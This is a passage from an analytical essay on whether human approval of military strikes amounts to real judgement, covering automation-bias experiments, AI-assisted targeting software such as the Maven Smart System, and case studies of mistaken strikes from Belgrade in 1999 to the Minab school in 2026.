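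Having someone to blame can also be convenient for everyone else. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares people who are blamed when an automated system fails to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash so that the driver doesn't. The person nearest to the failure takes the moral and legal responsibility despite having had little control, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish leaves open whether designers and managers intend this.

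One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level that mattered, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps. Two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. Elish agrees that the operators made things worse. But managers had ignored a filter that kept clogging, and the designers had built a control room that misled the operators.

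She wrote about power stations, airliners and self-driving cars, so applying her idea to targeting is an analogy. Armed forces that keep human approval for the sake of real accountability should give the approving officer time, evidence and a practical chance to refuse, and should investigate the software's developers as well as the officer after a mistake. If they keep it mainly to have someone to blame, they can leave the officer's formal authority in place while cutting the time and evidence available for the decision.

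The Patriot losses of 2003 don't fit the second pattern well, because investigators mostly blamed the system and the training instead of the operators. An approving officer is also unlikely to be convicted for an honest mistake. So far, Elish's idea is a warning about how armed forces could use human approval, and the public record does not show that they kept human approval for that reason.

### An Army design that keeps the last step

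Engineers have also proposed systems that keep a person for the last step only. *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence* describes one such design, by Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, who worked at the Army War College. The design is sometimes credited to West Point, the US military academy, because its website hosts the paper. The paper starts with the delay caused by human checking. If sensors scan an enemy base and software marks a thousand possible targets within seconds, each target must wait for an analyst to check it. With five analysts spending 30 seconds on each, the last target waits about 100 minutes. A mobile missile launcher would often have driven away by then.

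Their solution is a controller that decides which detections need checking. It takes account of four things:

- how confident the recognition model is that the target exists;
- how well the proposed weapon suits it;
- the likely danger to civilians and friendly troops;
- how much risk the commander is willing to accept on that mission.

The controller uses fuzzy logic, which relies on degrees instead of a single cut-off. A confidence score of 0.8, for instance, might count as partly "moderate" and partly "high". Detections that satisfy the rules move straight to the next stage, and the rest go to an analyst. If only 200 of 1,000 detections needed checking, five analysts would finish in 20 minutes. A commander under attack could accept more risk so that fewer detections go to an analyst.

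Every target that gets through still goes to an officer, who considers the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's guidance before authorising or refusing the strike. The designers reserve this step for people so that somebody is responsible for every mission. They know it could become the next bottleneck, so they propose giving the authority to several officers and letting a busy headquarters pass targets to another.

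The weak point is the confidence score. A function converts the network's outputs into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1 across the kinds of target it was trained to recognize. When the network processes something unlike its training images, the scores must still add up to 1, and one of those kinds may get a high score. Lowrance and colleagues give the example of a model trained on exposed vehicles in summer and then shown half-hidden ones in winter. They suggest having analysts spot-check the images for missed targets and retrain the model on its mistakes, which helps the next mission more than the current one.

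The design also changes the officer's job. The designers consider it safer to skip the analyst partly because an officer checks at the end, but that officer is then the first person to look at a target that skipped the analyst. Lowrance and colleagues compare their system to driver-assistance software, which a person supervises and takes over from when its confidence drops. Elish opens her article with a similar case, in which a self-driving Uber with a safety driver killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. When she wrote, the safety driver was the one facing possible criminal charges.

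### Missile defence and ground strikes

The explanations lead to different expectations about when people should give up the approval:

| Main reason for human approval | When people should give it up |
|---|---|
| Judgement is difficult | When they can define the target and the acceptable risk in advance |
| Command rests on personal authority | Rarely, even if the software is good |
| Strikes carry political risk | When a mistake would do the government little harm |
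| Someone must answer for deaths | When someone clearly answers for switching the system on |
| Adams: people are still fast enough | When speed and complexity exceed what they can handle |

Automatic missile defence supports Adams most clearly. Navies and armies had begun to let weapons fire without human approval two decades before he wrote, because crews had so little time to react. The same armed forces kept people in charge of bombing, so a habit of respecting command can't alone explain the difference.

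Speed doesn't fully explain it either. Users of the radar-hunting Harpy drone are not short of time, but they can describe the target's signal before launch. This fits Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument better than Adams's.

Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean, where there is little for a sensor to confuse with a target. But the Patriot losses showed that the sky is not so simple when allied aircraft are flying in it. Coalition leaders have good reason to fear the deaths of allied airmen, yet the panel that reviewed the losses did not propose ending automatic fire. Political risk and accountability were not enough to make an army insist on approving each shot when an incoming missile could kill many people.

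### Kosovo in 1999 and Iran in 2026

In NATO's air war over Kosovo in 1999, leaders in several capitals reviewed sensitive targets one by one. In 2026, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in a single day. One person reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break would have 86 seconds for each, so no president could have examined them all that day. Adams's forecast seems to be coming true for political leaders, if not for officers.

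The 2003 campaign over Iraq makes it doubtful that software was what freed senior leaders from approving individual targets. Commanders kept up a high daily rate of strikes with far less capable software, a very large staff and a matrix that delegated many approvals in advance. Governments had therefore found a way to stop reviewing most targets well before targeting cells used machine learning. The newer software may have reduced the number of people needed to keep up the pace, but it was delegation that relieved senior leaders of most approvals.

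Politics accounts for more of the change. The 1999 campaign depended on keeping NATO's 19 member governments together, which gave each an interest in what the others bombed. The United States could plan its strikes on Iran without their agreement. The type of war matters too. Lowrance and colleagues note that in two decades of counter-insurgency, staff might spend weeks or months preparing a strike on one person, while a war against a large army could produce thousands of targets a day. But Serbia also had a conventional army in 1999, so the type of enemy can't fully explain the change.

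A leader can also approve a list of targets before a war begins, and the Pentagon has not published who approved which targets, or when. If the most politically sensitive Iranian targets went to the White House one at a time, the difference from 1999 is much smaller than it appears from the strike totals.

### When jamming cuts the link

Drone attacks in Ukraine come closest to a controlled comparison. The drone, the target and the war are the same whether the pilot keeps control to the end or jamming cuts the link and software finishes the attack. Jamming makes it harder to insist on a pilot, because without the software the drone would probably miss. It doesn't make it any easier to judge whether the target is worth attacking or who might be standing beside it.

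Goldfarb and Lindsay could answer that the pilot has already made the judgement. That is reasonable when the drone is seconds away from a lorry on the front line, but less so when the approach is long or the road is busy. Bode is more worried. In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, she cites reports that Ukrainian loitering munitions (drones that circle before they dive) strike without human approval in the last stage of an attack, and she counts this among the signs that the human role is shrinking. Both descriptions can fit the same flight, since a person may have approved the target without anyone approving what was there when the drone arrived.

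This is the closest ground combat has come to Adams's forecast, though for a reason he did not emphasise. The pilots were fast enough and could understand what they saw, but they lost contact with the drone. The competitive pressure Saxon described is also present, since Russia and Ukraine both jam each other's drones and build software to get round the jamming.

Ukraine's rules still require a person to make the final decision, even though, if the account of the test near Bakhmut is right, it has had drones that could hunt soldiers on their own for about two years. The reasons may include principle, fear of hitting its own troops, and short supply, since few Ukrainian drones had any AI functions in 2024. But guidance modules are cheap, so supply will not limit Ukraine for long, and its rules will then be harder to keep.

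## Does approving a recommendation amount to judgement?

Ukraine's rules require a person to make the final decision, but a person can do that in two seconds, looking only at the recommendation. An approval adds judgement only if the officer would have refused a bad recommendation. In experiments since the 1990s, people have often accepted bad advice from computers, even when they could see evidence against it. Professional pilots have done so too, although training seems to help. No armed force appears to have published how many wrong recommendations its reviewers catch, so outsiders cannot tell how often targeting staff accept bad ones.

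### Two kinds of error

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it, or to miss what the machine does not flag. Psychologists call the first an error of commission, such as when an analyst accepts the label "missile launcher" on a fuel tanker. The second is an error of omission, such as when an officer approves a strike beside a clinic that is missing from the no-strike list, although the drone's picture shows ambulances outside.

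An approval step is better suited to catching wrong recommendations than omissions. A wrong recommendation appears on the officer's screen, but nothing prompts the officer to look for a clinic that the software has left out.

People can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which is known as algorithm aversion. An officer who refuses every recommendation shows no automation bias, but is not exercising much judgement either.

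### Students and pilots

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment in 1999, and Skitka describes the method in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press a button when their aircraft passed a point on a map or when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

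Each student faced 100 events over eight trials. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the unannounced events, compared with 3 per cent of the same events for students without it. Students followed the wrong instructions 65 per cent of the time, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Only one student never followed a wrong instruction, and almost a quarter followed all six.

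The students followed the aid's recommendations even though they underrated it. They guessed that it was right about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent, so blind faith doesn't explain their behaviour. Skitka suggested to Aviation Today (2000) that people take mental short cuts, make less effort when they share a task, and may treat a computer as an authority.

Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked and lost about six on the 12 where it failed. If their behaviour had stayed the same, the benefit would have disappeared once the aid failed on about a fifth of events. That calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, so a commander who most fears bombing the wrong building could accept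 only a much lower failure rate.

Experienced pilots made the same kind of mistake. In a simulator with displays like those of a Boeing 747-400, the researchers reminded pilots that they could check five other signs of an engine fire, then had the computer announce a fire that did not exist. Nearly all of them shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the computer's message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. They knew the procedure but didn't follow it, which is a reason to be cautious about official descriptions of how armed forces check targets.

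### Missile controllers and random advice

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, studied how controllers redirect the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that can change targets in flight. A controller watches several missiles on a map and redirects one if a more urgent target appears. Cummings tested a simple aid for choosing which missile to redirect. More automation did not necessarily lead to better choices, and her results pointed to a risk of automation bias. She concluded that designers should also work out which parts of the job to leave to the controller.

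*Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, a later study by Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues, examined how people planning missile strikes matched a limited stock of missiles to a list of missions. The researchers expected planners to rely more on the software when they were short of time. The planners did use it significantly more often, but they didn't significantly change their overall way of solving the problem. How often they used the software doesn't show how carefully they checked its answers.

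In 2024, Colin Holbrook and colleagues studied decisions to kill in simulated drone strikes. Participants judged from ambiguous images whether they were seeing enemies or civilians, and a robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their answer most of the time, and their accuracy fell substantially. Random advice contains no information about the target, so someone who is initially right seven times out of ten will be right only about three times out of ten on the answers they reverse because of it.

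### West Point cadets

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a much larger test, published in 2024, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Britain, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or an enemy. They then received a recommendation, attributed to either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing, and varied at random whether the advice was right.

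Automation bias varied with people's knowledge of AI but did not fall steadily as that knowledge increased. People with the least experience tended to distrust the machine, those with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. If the same holds for soldiers, a short course could make new operators more confident than their skill warrants.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the test in May 2025 with 236 West Point cadets. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had also been to university. The cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those in which the advice was right, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was about 8 per cent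 for cadets and 18 per cent for the public.

The cadets also paid more attention than the comparison group to what the researchers said about the adviser's testing. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was not. The description made almost no difference in the comparison group. An officer should respond to evidence of reliability in this way, provided the description is true.

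These results are encouraging for armed forces, but they don't show that military training caused the difference. The cadets knew more about AI, had volunteered for the study, and took the test three years after the public did. They were also better at recognising the aircraft, getting 77 per cent right in practice, against 52 per cent for the public. With only two possible answers, 52 per cent is barely better than guessing, so following the machine could be sensible for many of the public. The cadets' advantage remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but 20 errors by cadets are too few to support a conclusion about an army.

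The study's figures for algorithm aversion need more caution. Kahn and colleagues report it in about 45 per cent of trials for both groups, and conclude that people reject good advice much more often than they accept bad advice. But they seem to have counted as averse anyone who kept an answer when the advice was correct, including people whose answer was already correct. The published total of 1,592 trials fits that reading, since 702 people with five easy aircraft each and a four-in-nine chance of AI advice would produce about 1,560. The researchers acknowledge that some people may have kept their answers out of confidence rather than distrust of the machine.

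### From the laboratory to a headquarters

None of the percentages apply directly to a targeting staff. The students had nothing at stake, and the experimenters gave them wrong advice far more often than a usable system would. Trained staff also know what a launcher should look like and may remember the software confusing one with a crane, which should help them notice mistakes.

Recommendations are also harder to check in a real headquarters for other reasons. The students had gauges that were always right, and the cadets could check an easy aircraft against a printed guide, but an analyst deciding whether a man belongs to an armed group has no such reference. Staff also work long shifts under superiors who may want more targets. Reliable software can make the remaining errors harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made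 significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Better recognition models should therefore produce fewer wrong recommendations, but reviewers may catch a smaller share of those that remain.

Kahn and colleagues call their study the first direct experimental evidence of automation bias in a military population. Paul Lushenko has surveyed American cadets and officers and found that some groups trusted AI in principle but were conservative about how the military should use and supervise it. The pilots' questionnaire showed that attitudes are a poor guide to behaviour here. No published experiment seems to have tested serving officers reviewing targets that a language model has recommended or summarised. Results from labelled aircraft may not apply to that slower kind of checking.

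### Reviewing 1,000 nominations

The time allowed for review affects how many wrong targets reviewers approve, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose software and analysts nominate 1,000 targets, and 100 of them are wrong. One group of reviewers spends 20 seconds on each nomination and catches 30 per cent of the errors, while a second spends 20 minutes on each and catches 80 per cent. A third group spends 20 minutes on each of the 200 nominations that look riskiest, which contain 60 of the errors, and 20 seconds on each of the rest.

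| Time per nomination | Total hours | Errors caught | Errors let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 30 | 70 |
| 20 minutes | 333 | 80 | 20 |
| 20 minutes for the riskiest 200, 20 seconds for the rest | 71 | 60 | 40 |

In all three cases, an official could truthfully say that a person had approved every strike. The slow review takes about 328 hours more than the fast one and stops 50 more errors, or one for every six and a half extra hours. That is worth the time if each error would destroy a family's house, but a brigade under fire may not have the hours. A staff of 20 would need almost 17 hours each to give every nomination a 20-minute review.

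The mixed review stops twice as many errors as the fast one and takes about a fifth as long as the slow one, but it depends on someone knowing which nominations are risky. If staff sort nominations by the software's confidence score, a mistake with a high score will get the fast review. Sorting by likely harm to civilians is safer, because a house wrongly nominated as a target will then get the slow review whatever its score.

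The idea that reviewers catch more errors when they have more time is an assumption. An expert might recognise a tank in two seconds, while another hour with the same blurred photograph might add nothing. More time helps when the reviewer has something else to consult, such as a second sensor, the original intercept or a colleague who knows the street.

### "Accept, accept, accept"

A US Army officer, an artillery targeter who had at first been sceptical of the Maven Smart System, described his reviews to Katrina Manson as a run of clicks, "accept, accept, accept". The software showed him little about why it had flagged each possible target. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) reports that Manson thinks the pace is eroding the ability to cross-check, even though commanders still make the final decision.

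This is one man's experience, and we can't tell from it how many recommendations he wrongly accepted or whether anyone later checked his decisions. Clicking quickly may be reasonable if the boxes surround tanks in an open field. The lack of reasons is more worrying than the speed, because he would have had little to check even if he had slowed down.

GZERO Media also gives Manson's figures for how many targets the system could process in a day, about 1,000 before it included language models and 5,000 with them. "Process" could mean much less than a full review. Spending 20 minutes on each of 5,000 targets would take about 139 people working 12-hour shifts, while spending 20 seconds on each would take three. An armed force that increases the number of targets without adding reviewers has in effect chosen shorter reviews, even if nobody explicitly decided to.

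Witnesses raised the same concern on 16 September 2026 before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives that holds hearings but does not write laws. The hearing page, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists five witnesses from advocacy groups, research institutes and a university. Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance argued that an approval button does not prove that a person is in control. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA spoke about how AI shortens the time for decisions, and the ethicist Joe Chapa spoke about audits and training. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, summarised the witnesses' message as a warning that human approval may not ensure control.

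Mysyshyn's point is logically sound, and the experiments support it, since the students and pilots were all free to ignore the computer. But this doesn't show that American officers approve targets without thinking, and none of the witnesses described inspecting the Maven Smart System in use. The Pentagon could answer them with records of how often officers refuse recommendations and how long reviews take, but it has not published any.

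### Several people, one source

Defenders of current practice can reply that the final approval is only one part of how armed forces choose targets. Nadibaidze and colleagues point out that targeting has many layers. An officer who spends 20 seconds on an approval may be relying on days of work by analysts, weapons specialists and lawyers. On this view, the time the officer takes is a poor measure of the judgement behind the decision.

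That reply is good when the reviewers check different things, or check the same thing against different evidence. If each of five reviewers independently catches 30 per cent of errors, only about 17 of the 100 wrong targets get past all of them, fewer than with the single slow reviewer. Five 20-second reviews of all 1,000 nominations would take just 28 hours. But if all five read the same label on the same image, the later reviewers may catch almost none of the errors the first one missed. Many people can then sign off on a target that rests on one unverified detection. Israeli commanders faced this risk when their reports did not distinguish an algorithm's finding from a human source's.

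Shared work can also make each person less careful. Skitka therefore tested two-person crews and found that they were as likely as people working alone to miss events that an automated aid did not announce and to follow its wrong instructions. Lawyers and weapons specialists have separate jobs, unlike the paired students, but a lawyer who has to assume that a target has been correctly identified cannot correct a misidentification.

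Another defence is that software gives people more time to check recommendations. By Drew Cukor's figures, analysts once had about 22 minutes of a 12-hour shift left for analysis after gathering data. If software halved the gathering time, each analyst would gain almost six hours per shift, enough for 17 reviews of 20 minutes each.

Whether analysts use the hours that way depends mostly on their commanders. Skitka's study gives a small reason for doubt, because the computer aid took over much of the students' monitoring but they did not get better at the joystick task or find the work easier. Manson's figures for the Maven Smart System also suggest that US forces have at least prepared to spend the time on more targets.

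### Training and accountability

Training is the most widely accepted remedy for automation bias. Nearly 60 governments have endorsed a declaration on military AI that calls for users to understand a system's limits, partly to reduce this bias. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, recommend qualification standards for users along with better interfaces, because even well-trained pilots can show the bias.

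In Skitka's crew study, training about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions that participants followed, but not the number of unannounced events they missed. Targeting officers therefore need to learn to distrust recommendations and also to practise searching the scene for what the software has left out, preferably with the markings switched off. Analysts who never work without the markings may gradually lose this skill, a concern that Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* attributes to researchers who study "cognitive offloading".

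Telling people that they will have to answer for their decisions may not improve those decisions. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tried this with airline pilots and found no significant effect on performance. Pilots who already felt personally accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. If the finding holds for soldiers, naming a responsible officer will improve decisions only where officers take that responsibility seriously and have the means to check the software's recommendations.

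### Showing the evidence

A score of 0.93 beside a box drawn around an object gives an analyst little to question. The display could instead show the image, its age, the other sensors that detected the object, and any contrary evidence. Whether this helps depends on why people follow wrong advice. Skitka distinguished between people who never look at the other evidence and people who look but give it too little weight. Displaying the evidence should help the first group much more than the second.

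Explanations can also increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or take a lot of effort to follow. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make users think critically and verify the output independently. One way to do this is to have the analyst identify the object before seeing the software's label. Horowitz and Kahn's participants did this, so the researchers could see who changed their minds after seeing the label. This takes time, and it can't work where the software chose which of 10,000 images the analyst would see.

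### Planted errors, logs and limits on pace

The quickest way to learn whether reviewers catch mistakes is to plant some for them to find. Airport security services do this by projecting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage. A targeting staff could mix 50 false nominations into a week's work. If reviewers rejected 40 of them, the estimated catch rate would be 80 per cent, give or take about 11 points, which is precise enough to distinguish a careful staff from one that catches 30 per cent. Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert, since Lyell and Coiera's review found that people were more vigilant when machines were less consistent.

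False nominations used to test reviewers must never lead to a strike, so the system would have to remove each one automatically as soon as the reviewer answered. Many commanders would accept such tests in exercises but not during a war. The false nominations also have to resemble real mistakes, such as a lorry shaped like a launcher, because reviewers who can spot a crude fake may still accept a more plausible one.

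Logs carry less risk than planted errors and can cover every decision. They can record how long reviewers spent, which sources they opened and how often they rejected a nomination. If a reviewer has accepted 900 nominations in a row, the software may be excellent or the reviewer may have stopped looking, and auditors need planted errors as well as the log to tell which. Reviewers who know about the log may open files just to leave a trace, so auditors would also have to compare some approvals with what later proved to be at the site.

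The most direct way for a commander to give reviewers enough time is to cap the number of nominations each person reviews in a shift. At 20 minutes per nomination, the cap for a 12-hour shift would be 36, and 1,000 nominations would require 28 reviewers. The limit would have to vary with the target, because a 20-minute minimum makes no sense for a rocket launcher that is already firing but is much easier to justify for a house whose occupants the staff have not identified.

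Armed forces have more reason to resist a cap than the other remedies, because it gives up some of the speed for which they bought the software. A cap also can't make reviewers think, because they can let 20 minutes pass without opening a file. But training, better displays and audits all depend on the reviewer having time to use them.

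## Why did human approval fail to stop mistaken strikes?

Reviewers with plenty of time can still approve an attack on the wrong target. In 2010 a drone crew watched a civilian convoy in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, for more than three hours before helicopters fired on it. The crew and the officer who approved the attack misjudged who was in the vehicles. In Belgrade in 1999 and in Minab, Iran, in 2026, the target file was wrong before any approving officer opened it. In Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, an aircrew mistook a hospital for its target, and staff at a headquarters that had the hospital on its no-strike list did not catch the error in time. Each time, someone other than the approving officer had information that should have stopped the attack.

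Human approval can fail even when the computer's data is correct. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US Navy's inquiry, found from the ship's data tapes that its Aegis system had correctly tracked the aircraft as climbing, but sailors at the consoles were calling out that it was descending towards them. One had also read a military identification code that probably came from a different aircraft, on the ground at Bandar Abbas. Captain Will Rogers, who was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, approved the launch about seven minutes after the airliner took off. Fogarty thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to unconsciously distort the data. In the Patriot losses of 2003, by contrast, the computer's label was wrong.

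### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999

On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war over Kosovo, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The bombs killed three Chinese journalists and wounded about 20 other people. The crew had meant to hit the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, roughly 300 metres away. CIA director George Tenet explained the mistake to a committee of the House of Representatives that July.

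The CIA had nominated the target. One of its officers had the directorate's street address but not its coordinates, so he estimated the building's location from the numbering of known addresses on a parallel street. Soldiers use similar methods to navigate on land, but Tenet said they were not suitable for aiming bombs. The location the officer estimated was the embassy's. Satellite images of the building showed no flag or other marking that analysts could recognise.

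Staff at US European Command and in the Pentagon reviewed the target, and President Clinton reportedly approved it. The reviewers weighed the directorate's military value and estimated the civilian harm, but they were looking at the wrong building. Checking the coordinates against several databases of protected places should have exposed the error. But China had moved its embassy in 1996, and all the databases still gave the old address, so the coordinates matched nothing in them.

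One intelligence officer doubted that the building was the directorate. By Tenet's account, the officer raised this with colleagues at his own level, but nobody with the power to remove the target acted. When he tried again on the day of the attack, the bomber was already on its way. The CIA later dismissed one officer and reprimanded six other people. China has never accepted that the bombing was an accident.

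### The convoy in Uruzgan, 2010

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, a Predator drone crew working from Nevada found three vehicles on a road in Uruzgan, where American special forces and Afghan soldiers were on an operation. Analysts in Florida, known as screeners, watched the same video and sent their observations by text chat. Intercepted radio calls suggested that Taliban fighters were gathering to attack, and the crew assumed that the convoy was part of this. When the passengers stopped to pray, the crew took it as a sign that they were Taliban.

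The vehicles were carrying more than 30 civilians, including women and children. The screeners reported seeing at least one child. The drone crew doubted it, and in later reports to the soldiers they described the children as adolescents. The ground force commander, an Army captain who relied on those reports, decided that the convoy threatened his men and approved an attack by two helicopters. By then the vehicles were about 12 kilometres from his soldiers and heading in another direction.

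Major General Timothy McHale, who led the Army's inquiry, found that up to 23 people had been killed. He criticised the Predator crew's "inaccurate and unprofessional" reporting and found that they had played down signs that the convoy was harmless. He also blamed the command posts above the captain, where staff had the information to question the attack but did not analyse it. An officer with a map could have seen that the supposed attackers were driving away. General Stanley McChrystal, the commander in Afghanistan, reprimanded four senior and two junior officers.

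### The hospital in Kunduz, 2015

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), killing at least 42 people. The attack lasted about half an hour according to the military, or about an hour according to MSF. The hospital was on the no-strike list, and MSF had given US forces its coordinates, most recently four days before the attack.

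US Central Command's investigation, published in April 2016, found that the gunship had taken off early to help troops under fire, so the crew had no proper briefing and no copy of the no-strike list for Kunduz. The aircraft's data link then failed, and headquarters could not send the missing information. Afghan forces wanted an attack on a government building that the Taliban had seized. The crew entered the correct coordinates, but they had moved away from the city to avoid a missile, which made their sensors less accurate, and the sensors pointed at an open field. The crew searched nearby for a compound that fitted the Afghans' description and settled on the hospital.

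When the aircraft came closer, the sensors pointed to the correct building, but the crew stayed with the building that matched the description. The ground force commander, a special forces major who could not see either building, approved the attack.

One check could still have stopped the strike. About a minute before firing, the crew sent their headquarters at Bagram air base the coordinates of the building they were about to attack. Staff there had a no-strike list that included the hospital, but did not realize that the coordinates were the hospital's. MSF phoned about 12 minutes after the first shots, but the attack was over before headquarters understood what was happening and called it off. The military disciplined 16 people. It concluded that some of them had broken the law of war and the rules of engagement, but that this was not a war crime because they had not intended to hit a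 hospital.

### The school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) gives the fullest account of the Pentagon's inquiry, based on unnamed officials involved in it. The newspaper reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 teachers killed, and Amnesty International counted 156 people, 120 of them children, according to SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

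*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported that the school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. In 2013 both were inside one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. A commercial satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and brightly painted walls. The American target file still listed the building as part of the base.

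In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to the official targeting database, MIDB, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Other staff reviewed the building several more times without correcting the database. MIDB dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual updates. Government auditors said in 2020 that it could not meet current needs. Its replacement is years late, and MIDB remains the authoritative source for both target lists and no-strike lists. An outdated entry can therefore put a building on a target list and keep it off a no-strike list.

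*US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), which summarises a CNN investigation, reports that before the war analysts updated the records of mobile and more dangerous targets first and left many fixed sites largely unchecked. That order was reasonable for finding missile launchers, because they move, but the use of a building can also change, and the analysts ran out of time. After relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, updating several thousand outdated target records took more than a year.

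Central Command also had the option of vetting its targets, which involves officials reviewing disputes about what a site is and looking at new images. A former senior intelligence official called it "unthinkable" to skip vetting for the first day of a war. Central Command did vet targets before the attack on Iran, so either the school did not go through the process or the process missed the error. Nobody has published the names of the officers who approved this target.

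In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that a general from outside Central Command would investigate the school strike (Fox News, *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, 2026). Stewart and Ali's *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* reported that investigators already thought US forces were probably responsible. The general submitted his findings in April. By mid-July, military leaders had still not ordered the intelligence review that is standard after such a strike, according to CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026). In October, Hegseth's advisers were planning to withhold the findings until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Both houses of Congress have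 drafted provisions to force the findings' release, but as of late November the Pentagon does not appear to have published them.

### What is known about AI at Minab

The evidence for outdated target data is strong. US officials have acknowledged the problem, several news organisations have reported it from their own sources, and anyone can compare the satellite images. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the independent experts on the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran also concluded that the missiles hit the building they were aimed at, which rules out a stray missile. The US government rejected the mission's findings.

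The evidence about AI is weaker. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on the AI in the Maven Smart System and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts could be true if the software worked as designed but staff relied on it for a check it did not perform, which would be automation bias.

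The school was already mislabeled when it was entered into Maven, and it was among the recommended targets for the first day. None of these accounts describes a recognition model mistaking the school for a base, or a language model proposing it as a target. The officials said Maven had cut work on such target lists from hours to minutes, but they did not say whether its algorithms had raised the school's priority or staff had simply used it to sort a list. Livingstone quotes a Ukrainian drone developer who saw in the strike a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare, but there is no sign that a weapon chose this target.

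CNN's sources said that the Pentagon's targeting systems marked some Iranian records as outdated, and that senior commanders approved strikes on the targets listed in them anyway. Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency" and that it contributed directly to the strike on the school. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that staff were waiting for a warning. The accounts could both be true if the warnings were in the databases but did not reach Maven's users, or if different people knew different things. The inquiry's findings should settle whether the school's own record carried a warning and who saw it.

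The UN mission also found that the United States had acted on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and had failed to verify it, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The officials quoted by the Los Angeles Times described the school as part of a list of naval sites. If the mission is right, planners had a recent report about the building and still did not check it properly. The mission concluded that US forces had known of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly, which it considered a war crime.

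### The offices meant to reduce civilian harm

The Pentagon began building teams to reduce civilian harm in 2022, after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. These teams map who lives and works around a target and suggest less risky ways to attack it. None of them reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were routine but not compulsory, and officials involved in the inquiry were unsure whether one would have exposed the mistake. By then, Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and the Pentagon's teams overall had lost about 90 per cent of their staff.

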